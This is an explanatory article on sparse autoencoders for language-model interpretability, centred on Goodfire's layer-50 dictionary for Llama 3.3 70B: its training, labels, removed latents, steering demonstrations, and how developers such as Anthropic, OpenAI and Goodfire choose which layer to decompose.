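# Choosing which layer of a language model to decompose, and the layer-50 decomposition of Llama 3.3 70B

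## What a layer is and what it means to decompose one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a city, a programming error or a sarcastic tone. Researchers use SAEs to study large language models and to change how they behave. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state changes at each one. Most SAEs cover a single layer, so whoever trains one has to choose a layer.

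In December 2024 Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, announced a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's openly available language model. The SAE was applied at layer 50 of 80, which Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* calls "an intermediate layer". Many later studies of the model have depended on that choice. Judging it requires knowing what a layer adds to the model's state and what an SAE does with the result.

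### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through the layers, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, lists 80 layers and a width of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3.3 70B has the same dimensions. So at every layer, each token in the prompt has its own vector of 8,192 numbers.

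A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately: it expands the vector to 28,672 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 8,192 numbers. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

vector after the block = vector before the block + attention update + MLP update

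In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, so an activation from one depth mixes contributions from every earlier block and contains nothing from later ones. Block 3's output stays in the sum after block 30 unless a block in between adds its negative. They saw hints of such cancellation in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

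The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons reading from and writing to it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model whose MLPs each have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25, that makes 100 times as many neurons as dimensions in the layers before and 100 times as many in the layers after. In Llama 3.3 70B, each MLP has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Goodfire took its activations after 51 blocks, where a stream of 8,192 numbers per token connects about 1.46 million earlier neurons to 0.83 million later ones.

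### Superposition

Most work on SAEs assumes that a model represents a feature, meaning some property of the text or of the model's own state, as a direction in activation space. If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If these directions all had to be at right angles to one another, a space of 8,192 dimensions could hold only 8,192 features.

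*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a model can store far more features than it has dimensions. It can represent features as almost perpendicular directions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This arrangement is called superposition. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most text, because two features that interfere will then seldom occur together.

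Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Two years later Goodfire still described the idea as largely an intuition with little evidence outside toy models, though it counted the success of SAEs as some support.

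If the picture is right, single neurons should be hard to interpret, and they often are. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This happens even inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives us some reason to expect features to line up with units. We have no such reason in the residual stream, because we could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 4,000th of the stream's 8,192 numbers to mean anything on its own, and we have to find the meaningful directions some other way.

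### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for them in data. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, sets out the equations for the smaller Llama 3 8B, and the company described its 70B method as broadly consistent with them. For an activation x:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec h + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result h is the code, which has one number for each latent (a unit of the SAE). There are typically several times more latents than dimensions in x. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x_hat is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

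Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise:

loss = squared distance between x and x_hat + β × sum of the entries of h

The distance term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes latent activity, which pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few latents, and a larger β leads to fewer. The loss does not measure whether latents are interpretable, though empirically they often are. After training, Goodfire labeled the latents by collecting texts on which each latent was active and asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, what those texts had in common.

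The reconstruction x_hat is never perfect, so x = x_hat + ε, where ε is the reconstruction error. When Goodfire steers a model by changing a latent, it decodes the altered code and adds the original ε back, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. It then runs the remaining layers.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.866) and blue is (−0.5, −0.866). These are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

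Suppose an SAE has learned these three directions as its decoder columns, uses the same three as its encoder rows, and has biases of zero. The encoder then computes how far the activation points along each direction, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The table shows the results for three inputs.

| Features present (strength 1 each) | x | Before the ReLU (red, green, blue) | Code h | Active latents | x_hat | Squared error |
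|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Red, green | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | (0.25, 0.433) | 0.25 |
| Red, green, blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Red alone causes no errors because its interference with green and blue is negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. L0, the average number of active latents per token, is 1 over these three inputs. Goodfire reports an L0 of 121 for the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary.

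When red and green are both present, the SAE activates the right two latents, but at half their proper strength. The correct code, (1, 1, 0), would rebuild the activation exactly, but no ReLU encoder can produce it here without giving wrong codes for other inputs. The red latent would have to equal 1 for red alone, for red with green and for red with blue. Those three points do not lie on a line, so the only linear-plus-bias function that equals 1 at all of them equals 1 everywhere, including on pure green, where it should be 0. In thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so each overlap causes less error.

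In the last row, all three features are present but their directions cancel, so the SAE's reconstruction is perfect even though it detects none of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same problem with shades of color, where a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. If at most two features can be present at once, each point has only one possible set of strengths. Features in superposition can be recovered only to the extent that they are sparse, and a small reconstruction error alone does not prove that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

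The sparsity penalty adds another distortion, called shrinkage, in which the SAE systematically underestimates how active a feature is. For pure red, whose true strength is 1, a code of strength s has a loss of (1 − s)² + βs, which is smallest at s = 1 − β/2. With β = 1, the SAE would therefore assign red a strength of 1/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use this example to explain shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

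### Fidelity

Squared error treats every direction alike, but some errors matter to a language model much more than others. The usual check is to run the model on text, put x_hat in place of x at the chosen layer, let the later layers continue and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. The measure of "worse" is the cross-entropy loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Goodfire defines fidelity by comparing this with what happens when the SAE's output is zero:

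fidelity = (loss with the SAE − normal loss) / (loss with the output zeroed − normal loss)

As printed, the formula gives 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that does as much harm as zeroing, so a low fidelity is good. The more common "loss recovered", which Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, is one minus this ratio, so a perfect SAE scores 1. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a formula that looks different but is equivalent to loss recovered. Anyone comparing numbers from different groups needs to check whether high or low values are better in each.

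High scores on loss recovered are also easier to get than they seem. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly all the model's information about the text, so almost any reconstruction does better. In a made-up example where the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.1 with the SAE and 12 with zeroing, loss recovered is 0.99, even though the SAE lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 10% on average.

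A more serious worry comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compared trained SAEs with baselines that keep some of their weights at or near random values. A baseline whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their starting point came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on the loss-based measures, and sometimes beat them. *SAEBench* treats good scores on sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right. Bad scores are a reason to distrust a dictionary, but its latents may still be meaningless when the scores are good.

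Loss recovered can exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a value of 1.03, which means that the model predicted better from the reconstruction than from its own activation. The method uses the next token as a target when it selects layers, and the paper discusses whether the gain is an artefact of that.

### How to count layers

"Layer 50" is slightly ambiguous. The dictionary is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, and the file's original name ended in `model.layers.50.pt`. In the Hugging Face code for Llama, the blocks run from `model.layers.0` to `model.layers.79`, so number 50 is the fifty-first. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents, lists the dictionary under "Resid Post", the residual stream after the block. The SAE therefore works on the vector after 51 of the 80 blocks.

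Other papers count layers differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives Llama 3 8B 33 layers, presumably by counting the embedding along with the model's 32 blocks. On that count, the output of `model.layers.50` would be position 51 in the stream.

Researchers compare layers across models of different sizes by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 50 of 80 is at 62.5%. Goodfire also trained a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32, which is at 59.4%. Counting completed blocks instead gives 63.75% and 62.5%, assuming that the smaller model's label also starts from zero. Differences of this size hardly matter for a question about depth, but an off-by-one error when loading the dictionary feeds it activations from a layer it was not trained on. Relative depth is only a convenient measure,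 since two models may perform different computations at the same relative depth.

### Cross-layer superposition

A feature may be only partly present in the residual stream at a given depth, rather than either present or absent as assumed so far. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) points out that because every block adds to the stream, two neighbouring blocks can act almost as if they ran in parallel. If a computation needs fewer steps than the model has layers, the model can divide one step between several blocks. Cross-layer superposition is the hypothesis that models do this, so that several layers each add part of the same feature and a single layer shows only part of it.

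*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gave this as one reason to train SAEs on the residual stream, which accumulates the pieces, instead of on the output of one MLP. But the residual stream at a given layer contains only the pieces added so far. Suppose that `model.layers.48` adds 40% of a feature, `model.layers.50` another 30% and `model.layers.53` the last 30%. An SAE trained on the output of `model.layers.50` gets only 70% of the feature. Even if someone sets the corresponding latent to zero, `model.layers.53` can still add the last 30%. Goodfire suspected something like this in Llama 3 8B, where some latents steered the model reliably and others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

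A feature that one block adds and later blocks leave unchanged also appears at many depths, but it is complete at each of them. *fmxcoders*, a paper on dictionaries that cover several layers at once, counts both cases among features that span layers, along with features that emerge in stages. These cases are hard to tell apart by observation. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature that grows stronger from layer to layer could be arriving in pieces, or one layer could have produced it in full and the next only amplified it.

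## The decomposition of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 50

Goodfire's post of 23 December 2024 mostly covers what the dictionary contains and how it can be used to steer the model. For the training method, Goodfire refers readers to its earlier post on Llama 3 8B, whose SAE it trained at layer 19. Most of what is known about the method therefore comes from the smaller model, and some details may differ for the larger one.

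### Collecting the activations

Both SAEs were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of one million conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire confirms this for the 70B SAE on its model card. The dataset appeared in 2023, more than a year before Llama 3.3, so other models wrote the replies in it. The 70B SAE learned from the activations Llama 3.3 70B produced while reading those conversations.

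Goodfire describes the collection steps only for the 8B model. It ran the text through the model and collected the activation of every token at the chosen layer in a buffer, which it calls harvesting. Whenever the buffer was full, Goodfire shuffled its contents and wrote them to disk, and it later trained the SAE on the shuffled files. Without the shuffling, a training batch might consist of neighbouring tokens from a few conversations, so the SAE would train on one narrow set of topics after another.

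Storage is a constraint at this scale. A layer-50 activation has 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so the activations for 100 million tokens would fill about 1.6 terabytes. Goodfire has not said how many tokens it used.

### Why chat data

Goodfire tried other text for the 8B model before settling on LMSYS-Chat-1M. SAEs trained on web text, or on activations from a model without chat training, produced interesting latents that transferred less well to chat. Goodfire guesses that this is because some features that strongly influence the reply, such as one for answering in a certain style, may be present mainly on special tokens. These tokens mark parts of a chat model's input, such as the start of the user's turn. Web text does not contain them, so those features would never appear in the training data of an SAE that uses it.

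Goodfire also mixed chat data with web text. The latents became more diverse and many were interpretable, but more were dead (never active) or very rarely active. They also seemed much less suitable for steering, though Goodfire calls this a "qualitative impression". Goodfire conjectured that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes a good target for intervention. If the data became more diverse without growing in size, each feature would get fewer examples, and more latents would be interpretable but not yet good targets for intervention.

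This is weak evidence for the 70B dictionary. Goodfire made the comparison at layer 19 of a smaller model and published no numbers from it. Goodfire also expected mixed data to do better once it scaled up training, yet it used only LMSYS-Chat-1M for the 70B model.

Training the SAE only on chat data makes it harder to draw conclusions about depth. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, Llama 3.3 70B may not represent that concept at layer 50, or people may have rarely brought it up with chatbots in 2023. Goodfire did find the range of concepts "surprisingly broad" for an SAE trained this way.

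### Training

The 8B SAE uses the ReLU encoder and loss described above, with an L1 penalty as the sparsity term. Goodfire tuned β and took its other settings from an update Anthropic published in April 2024. When Goodfire announced the open weights of the 8B and 70B dictionaries, it named the same update as its starting point but did not list what it changed afterwards.

Goodfire deliberately made a conservative choice in using a plain ReLU. Newer designs existed by September 2024, such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token, and JumpReLU, which ignores activity below a learned threshold. They did better on some proxy measures, but they also seemed to produce some latents that are active on a very large share of tokens. This worried Goodfire, which did not want to delay its first release to investigate.

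Halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty in the printed loss without changing the reconstruction. SAE training normally prevents this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or including it in the penalty. Goodfire's post doesn't specify a remedy, so presumably it is among the settings taken from Anthropic.

The L1 penalty also has a side effect that Goodfire noticed when steering the 8B model. The SAE often learned several "echo" latents that seem to respond to similar inputs. Two latents with the same direction and a strength of 1/2 each rebuild the activation as well as one latent with a strength of 1, and the penalty is the same:

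1/2 + 1/2 = 1

So training does not push the SAE to merge them. A penalty on the square root of each activation would, because √(1/2) + √(1/2) is about 1.41, which is greater than 1.

Goodfire could usually strengthen a behaviour by raising one latent, but to prevent a behaviour it often had to set several latents to negative values. It suggested that this might be due to self-repair, in which later parts of the model amplify an added feature and restore a removed one.

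### The size of the dictionary

The released file takes up 4.3 GB, according to Goodfire's file list on Hugging Face, and it holds 32-bit numbers, which need four bytes each. The model card does not give the number of latents, but we can work it out. Each latent has a row of 8,192 numbers in the encoder and a column of 8,192 in the decoder. With 65,536 latents, the two matrices need:

65,536 × 8,192 × 2 × 4 bytes = 4,294,967,296 bytes

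The biases add about 0.3 MB. The file size is rounded, so it fits any width from roughly 64,900 to 66,400 latents. Neuronpedia has a page for latent 65,498, so there are at least 65,499 latents if the numbering starts from zero. The obvious candidate in the remaining range is 65,536, which is exactly eight times the width of the residual stream.

An L0 of 121 then means that the SAE rebuilds each activation from about 0.18% of its latents, and that the average latent is active on one token in 540. In an older copy of the 8B post, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, Goodfire's chief scientist McGrath (2024) plotted a histogram of how often each latent fires. In his experience, a good SAE's histogram has a single peak at around one token in a thousand, while the SAEs trained on mixed data had several peaks. The average for the 70B dictionary is in a plausible range, but we can't tell from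 the average whether there is one peak or several, and Goodfire did not publish the 70B histogram.

McGrath also doubted that L0 is a good indicator of an SAE's quality. At least for values below 100, he had not found much truth in many researchers' belief that SAEs with a lower L0 are more interpretable. L0 counts every latent above zero equally, whether it contributes almost nothing or dominates the activation. For steering, though, Goodfire wrote in the 70B post that SAEs work better when they are narrower and sparser than usual.

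### Labels

Goodfire describes its labelling method only for the 8B model. For each latent, it showed Claude texts that covered the whole range from weak to strong activation. This matters because a latent's strongest examples can fit a single concept much better than the rest do.

Goodfire then tested the labels in two ways. In the simpler test, a language model received a label and had to tell a text that activated the latent from one that didn't. For the harder test, Goodfire looked up the ten latents with the most similar labels, and the language model had to pick the right text out of four. Goodfire reported that its labels could distinguish even similar latents.

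Both tests check whether a label predicts when a latent is active, not what the latent does to the model's output. Goodfire had trouble labelling many of the most influential latents, which often fire on special tokens or punctuation. Claude tended to label these as being about the token, but the important part was the information about the context that the model had stored there. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which used the 70B dictionary, calls Goodfire's labels unreliable for many latents.

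The dictionary now has two sets of labels. Goodfire offered its own only through its API. Neuronpedia generated new ones with a small Google model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and shows how each latent behaves on 10,000 LMSYS prompts of 128 tokens. Neuronpedia's label for latent 65,446 is "`Canvas` is wrapped, `.get` will return", which seems to be about programming, but the words that the latent's direction promotes most include "successfully", "first" and "initially". One odd case is weak evidence about the error rate, but anyone who relies on a label should check the latent's activations and effects, and should state which set the label comes from.

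### Removed latents

Before release, Goodfire removed latents it considered harmful and some dead ones. These made up about 3.5% of the 70B dictionary, or roughly 2,300 latents if the width is 65,536, and about 30% of the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Goodfire did not publish how many of the removed latents were harmful and how many were dead, so we can infer very little from the difference in percentages about how much harmful content each model represents.

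Most of the harmful latents were related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which Goodfire traced to parts of the LMSYS data. Goodfire offered the full dictionaries to safety researchers on request and argued that releasing SAEs for models of this capability would not meaningfully raise risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion.

Goodfire seems to have kept the removed latents' places in the file, so the other latents kept their original numbers. Deleting 3.5% of the 65,536 latents from the matrices would have left about 63,200 and shrunk the file to 4.1 GB, but the file is larger than that, and Neuronpedia has a latent numbered 65,498. A researcher who searches the public dictionary for a latent about violent crime and finds none can't conclude that layer 50 doesn't represent it, because Goodfire may have removed that latent.

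### The feature map

Goodfire published an interactive map on which each latent is a point. It made the map with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. Then it places all the points on a plane and moves them until linked points are close together and unlinked points are further apart.

Latents with related labels often clustered together. Goodfire mentions one cluster for biomedical knowledge and several each for physics and programming. Latents related to names were also grouped together, including those for placeholders, citations and name prefixes. A large, detailed cluster covered sounds and individual characters. Goodfire wondered whether its latents suffer from absorption, a known problem in which a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to activate on some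 of those words because a more specific latent activates instead. Other clusters contained latents for finely distinguished types of behaviour, though Goodfire had not yet verified that these latents affect the model differently.

Some latents sat far from the main body of the map, alone or in small groups. Many of them respond to special tokens or to text that recurs in every chat, such as the line with the model's knowledge cutoff date. Goodfire suggested that because activations on special tokens are often very large, their latents may also have large magnitudes, which would place them far from the others. It also suggested that the model and the SAE may have memorised text that recurs so often, and that memorised strings may be represented differently from general concepts.

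Both explanations should be testable. The first only works if the map's distances depend on the vectors' lengths, so one could rescale all vectors to the same length, redraw the map and see whether the isolated points rejoin the rest. To test the second, one could reword the cutoff line and check whether the latents still fire. Goodfire reported neither test and did not state which vectors or distance measure it used for the map.

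It is easy to read too much into a map like this, because a plane cannot reproduce the distances in a space with thousands of dimensions. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, compared with 8,193 points in 8,192 dimensions. Superposition predicts nearly equal distances between most latents. If most latent directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, most pairs are about 1.41 (the square root of 2) apart. A latent for physics would then be about as far from one for pirates as from one for commas, but the map may put one of them much closer.

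The gap between two clusters therefore carries little information. The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because UMAP adjusts its scale around each point, so a tight group and a loose one can look much the same. Even two points that touch may be unrelated, since the plane doesn't have enough room to keep all unrelated points apart. Comparing two latents' directions in the original space is a better way to find out whether they are similar. Neuronpedia's pages list other latents ranked by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two directions.

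The map shows that an SAE at layer 50 finds many recognisable concepts. It can't show that layer 50 is better at this than layer 30 or 70, because Goodfire published no map for another layer.

### Steering

Goodfire used gradients to help users of the 8B preview find latents worth changing. It took the score of the token that the model had just predicted and subtracted the average score of all tokens. It then calculated how strongly each latent at each position in the text affected this difference, added up the results over all positions, and suggested the latents with the highest totals. Subtracting the average filters out latents that raise every token's score by the same amount and so don't change the probabilities.

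The next step is to change a latent's value and add back the reconstruction error ε, as described earlier. Because the decoder is linear, almost everything cancels:

new activation = old activation + (new value − old value) × direction of the latent

Steering thus adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. The reconstruction error cancels out, so an SAE with poor fidelity can still steer well if the direction is good. So even if Goodfire had published its SAE's fidelity, we would not have learned much from it about how well layer 50 works for steering.

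Goodfire demonstrated steering the 70B model with a latent for talking like a pirate. It asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy at various steering strengths and had Claude rate how coherent and pirate-like each answer was, from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech | No errors reported |
| 0.5 (approximately) | Full shift to pirate speech, and a sharp rise in the rating | Accuracy slowly declines from here |
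| 0.6 | Pirate speech | Mostly correct, but the size of the galaxy is wrong |
| 1.0 | Pirate speech | Many errors, with nautical units such as knots and far smaller magnitudes |
| 1.4 | Pirate speech, and still a high rating | Every factual claim is wrong |

The style changes abruptly, while factual accuracy declines over a wide range of steering strengths. Goodfire did not know how steering damages factual recall. For the 8B model, it had scaled interventions so that 1 was the highest value a latent reached in the texts used for labelling. If the 70B post uses the same scale, the errors at 0.6 occur well within the latent's normal range, but the post does not specify the unit.

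Claude gave a high rating at 1.4 because it was not asked about accuracy. Goodfire suggested a separate check for factual errors and warned that the evaluation might still miss other problems. Ignoring accuracy could also distort a comparison of layers. If steering at two layers produced equally perfect pirate speech, Claude could give both the same score even if only one introduced factual errors. The demonstration covers one latent, one question and one layer, so it shows that steering at layer 50 can work and can introduce factual errors, but not how steering at other layers would compare.

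Goodfire also built AutoSteer, a tool that takes a short description of the desired behaviour and picks the latents and their strengths. In a demonstration from Goodfire's announcement of its programming interface, the system turned up a latent for refusal only when it detected a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

### Unpublished measurements

Goodfire said it generally prefers to steer around the middle of a model, but it published no results from any other layer of Llama 3.3 70B. We don't know whether it tried several layers and picked the best or trained only at layer 50. It also didn't publish the dictionary's fidelity, the number of training tokens or the value of β. Neuronpedia's page for the dictionary shows "No Configuration Found" where training settings would normally appear.

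Since the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can measure the fidelity. McGrath found the measure useful for catching bugs but noisy and expensive, since it takes three runs of the model on every text, and he pointed out that small differences in loss can hide large differences in capability. Loss falls only slowly as developers spend more computing power on training, following a power law:

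loss ∝ compute^(−γ)

In the made-up example from earlier, an SAE scored 0.99 on loss recovered but raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.1. With γ = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, that 5% increase is equivalent to training the model with only 38% of the compute. So even an excellent fidelity score for the 70B dictionary would not show how much of the model's ability survives in the reconstruction.

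Outsiders can't easily find out how other layers compare, because they would need to train SAEs at other depths of the same model with the same data and settings, and Goodfire has not fully disclosed the settings. Goodfire acknowledged that its SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation. It attributed this partly to limited training data and partly to SAEs in general not fully reconstructing activations. It did not know why reconstruction is incomplete. One possibility is that some features are not directions, in which case no SAE of this kind could capture them. Early evidence suggested that making SAEs bigger would not fully solve the problem.

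### Release and later history

At first, outsiders could use the dictionary only through Ember, the programming interface that Goodfire launched on the same day as the 70B post. Goodfire promised to release the weights within weeks and announced their release on its blog on 10 January 2025. The files on Hugging Face have not changed since the following day. Neuronpedia dates the release to February 2025, which appears to be a mistake or a later listing date.

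The SAE is small, but using it requires activations from Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters alone take up about 140 GB at two bytes each. In November 2025 it became much easier to work with the SAE without the hardware to run that model. Neuronpedia's user update *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced pages for the individual latents and a way to run the model with the SAE on one's own prompts, up to four at a time with at most 256 tokens each. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November.

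In a February 2026 note on the 8B post, Goodfire said it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. This removed AutoSteer and the documented way to get Goodfire's labels, so researchers can no longer exactly repeat earlier experiments that depended on them. Goodfire still listed the dictionary's weights on Hugging Face in September 2026.

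## The reasons developers give for their choice of layer

Goodfire's post on the 70B dictionary gives no reason for choosing layer 50 in particular. Other developers have explained their choices, usually in a sentence or two, and their reasons favour different depths. Most of these reasons are expectations, and the published tests used smaller models.

### Anthropic: halfway through

In 2024 Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Templeton and colleagues say they chose this location because of the compute required, cross-layer superposition and the features they expected to find there.

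One argument for decomposing the residual stream is that it is narrower than the hidden layer of an MLP, so an SAE for it takes less compute to train and run. In Llama 3.3 70B, this would reduce the SAE's compute by a factor of 3.5 for the same number of latents. But the stream is equally wide at every depth, so its width is not a reason to prefer the middle layers. Collecting activations does take somewhat less compute at earlier layers, because the model runs fewer blocks. For layer 50, it has to run only 51 of the 80.

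Cross-layer superposition isn't a reason to choose a middle layer either, since on its own it would make the last layer the best choice. An SAE on a layer halfway through the model still misses whatever later layers add to a feature, as Templeton and colleagues concede.

Templeton and colleagues also chose the middle layer because earlier work suggested it was likely to contain interesting, abstract features, and they did find such features there. One latent responds both to security flaws in code and to abstract discussion of such flaws. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to it in images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. But all three SAEs come from the same layer, so these results don't establish whether a layer one-third or two-thirds of the way through the model has more or fewer abstract features.

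Had the developers trained SAEs at other depths, they would still have needed a way to score them before choosing a layer. Anthropic used the training loss as a proxy for interpretability, and its researchers said they had no principled way to measure what they really wanted.

### OpenAI: near the end

OpenAI chose a much later layer for GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, which would be about layer 66 in an 80-layer model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted a layer near the end because it should contain many features "without being specialized for next-token predictions". The final layers turn the model's state into scores for the next token, so they may drop information that this prediction doesn't need.

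Anthropic wanted abstract features and OpenAI wanted many features, so both could be right about which layer to choose. A model might have its most abstract features halfway through and its largest number of features later.

OpenAI also compared layers, but its published comparison covers only GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, and scored them in several ways.

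| Measure | Depth with the better scores |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Early |
| Harm to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Early |
| How well short patterns of tokens explain the latents | Early |
| How well a single latent matches a known property of the text, such as its sentiment or language | Late |
| Whether removing a latent changes the scores of only a few next tokens | Late |

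Early layers probably score higher partly because a token's vector there still depends mostly on the token itself. The vector is therefore easy to reconstruct, and short token patterns describe the SAE's latents well. An SAE can score well on these measures without containing anything that would interest a researcher.

Reconstruction error rose with depth but fell again near the output, while the harm to predictions kept growing. A developer who chose the later layer with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have chosen one where the remaining errors harmed predictions the most.

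Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 of GPT-2 small after early results from the last layer were "qualitatively worse". That is a reason to avoid the last layer, but it gives little reason to prefer layer 8 to layer 6. They describe layer 8 as three-quarters of the way through the model, which is correct if it is the ninth block and the activations are taken after it. For GPT-4 they used a layer five-sixths of the way through, and we can't tell from their published comparison whether that was better than three-quarters or one-half.

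The GPT-4 results also give a real example of how loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. OpenAI's SAE had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. In GPT-2 small, reconstruction harmed prediction more at later layers, so an SAE halfway through GPT-4 might have done less harm, but OpenAI reported no such test.

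### Goodfire: steering or classification

Goodfire wrote in its 70B post that the choice of layer depends on what the SAE is for. It said that steering benefits from narrower, sparser SAEs around the middle of the model, and that classification (using latents to detect some property of a text) is "likely to benefit" from broader SAEs early or late in the model, depending on the task. Goodfire gave no figures for either claim. It based the preference for narrow, sparse SAEs on its own experience, and its wording on classification suggests an expectation more than a result.

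A difference of this kind plausibly arises because steering only works if later layers act on the intervention, while a classifier doesn't need later layers. Steering therefore has to happen early enough to leave some layers after it, but late enough that the model already represents the concept. A classifier can use whichever layer makes the property easiest to read, perhaps an early one for spelling and a later one for the answer the model is about to give.

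The claim is hard to test as it stands because width and depth change together. If a wide SAE at layer 70 classified texts better than a narrow one at layer 50, either difference could be the reason, or both. A fair test would be to train narrow and wide SAEs at each of several layers and compare them on both tasks.

Goodfire offered the 70B latents, all from layer 50, for both steering and classification. By Goodfire's own account, the dictionary should be better suited to steering than to classification. Goodfire thought that combining two newer methods, crosscoders and Matryoshka SAEs, could plausibly resolve the conflict between the two uses. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that a user can choose how many latents to work with.

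### The layers chosen for large models

Goodfire has since released dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, a 61-layer reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer open model from OpenAI.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers ten models and decomposes the layer numbered half the total in each, from layer 3 of 6 in the smallest to layer 40 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, avoids the choice by providing dictionaries for every layer of seven models. The table lists some of these choices by relative depth.

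| Model | Chosen by | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | Middle | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire | 19 of 32 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Goodfire | 37 of 61 | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Goodfire | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Not numbered | 83.3% |
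| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen Team | All 64 | All |

Goodfire's four choices are within about three percentage points of one another in relative depth, although the models range from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Goodfire may have run a separate search for each model and ended up at about the same depth every time, but it seems more likely to me that it used a rule of thumb of about 60%. Goodfire has published nothing that would settle this.

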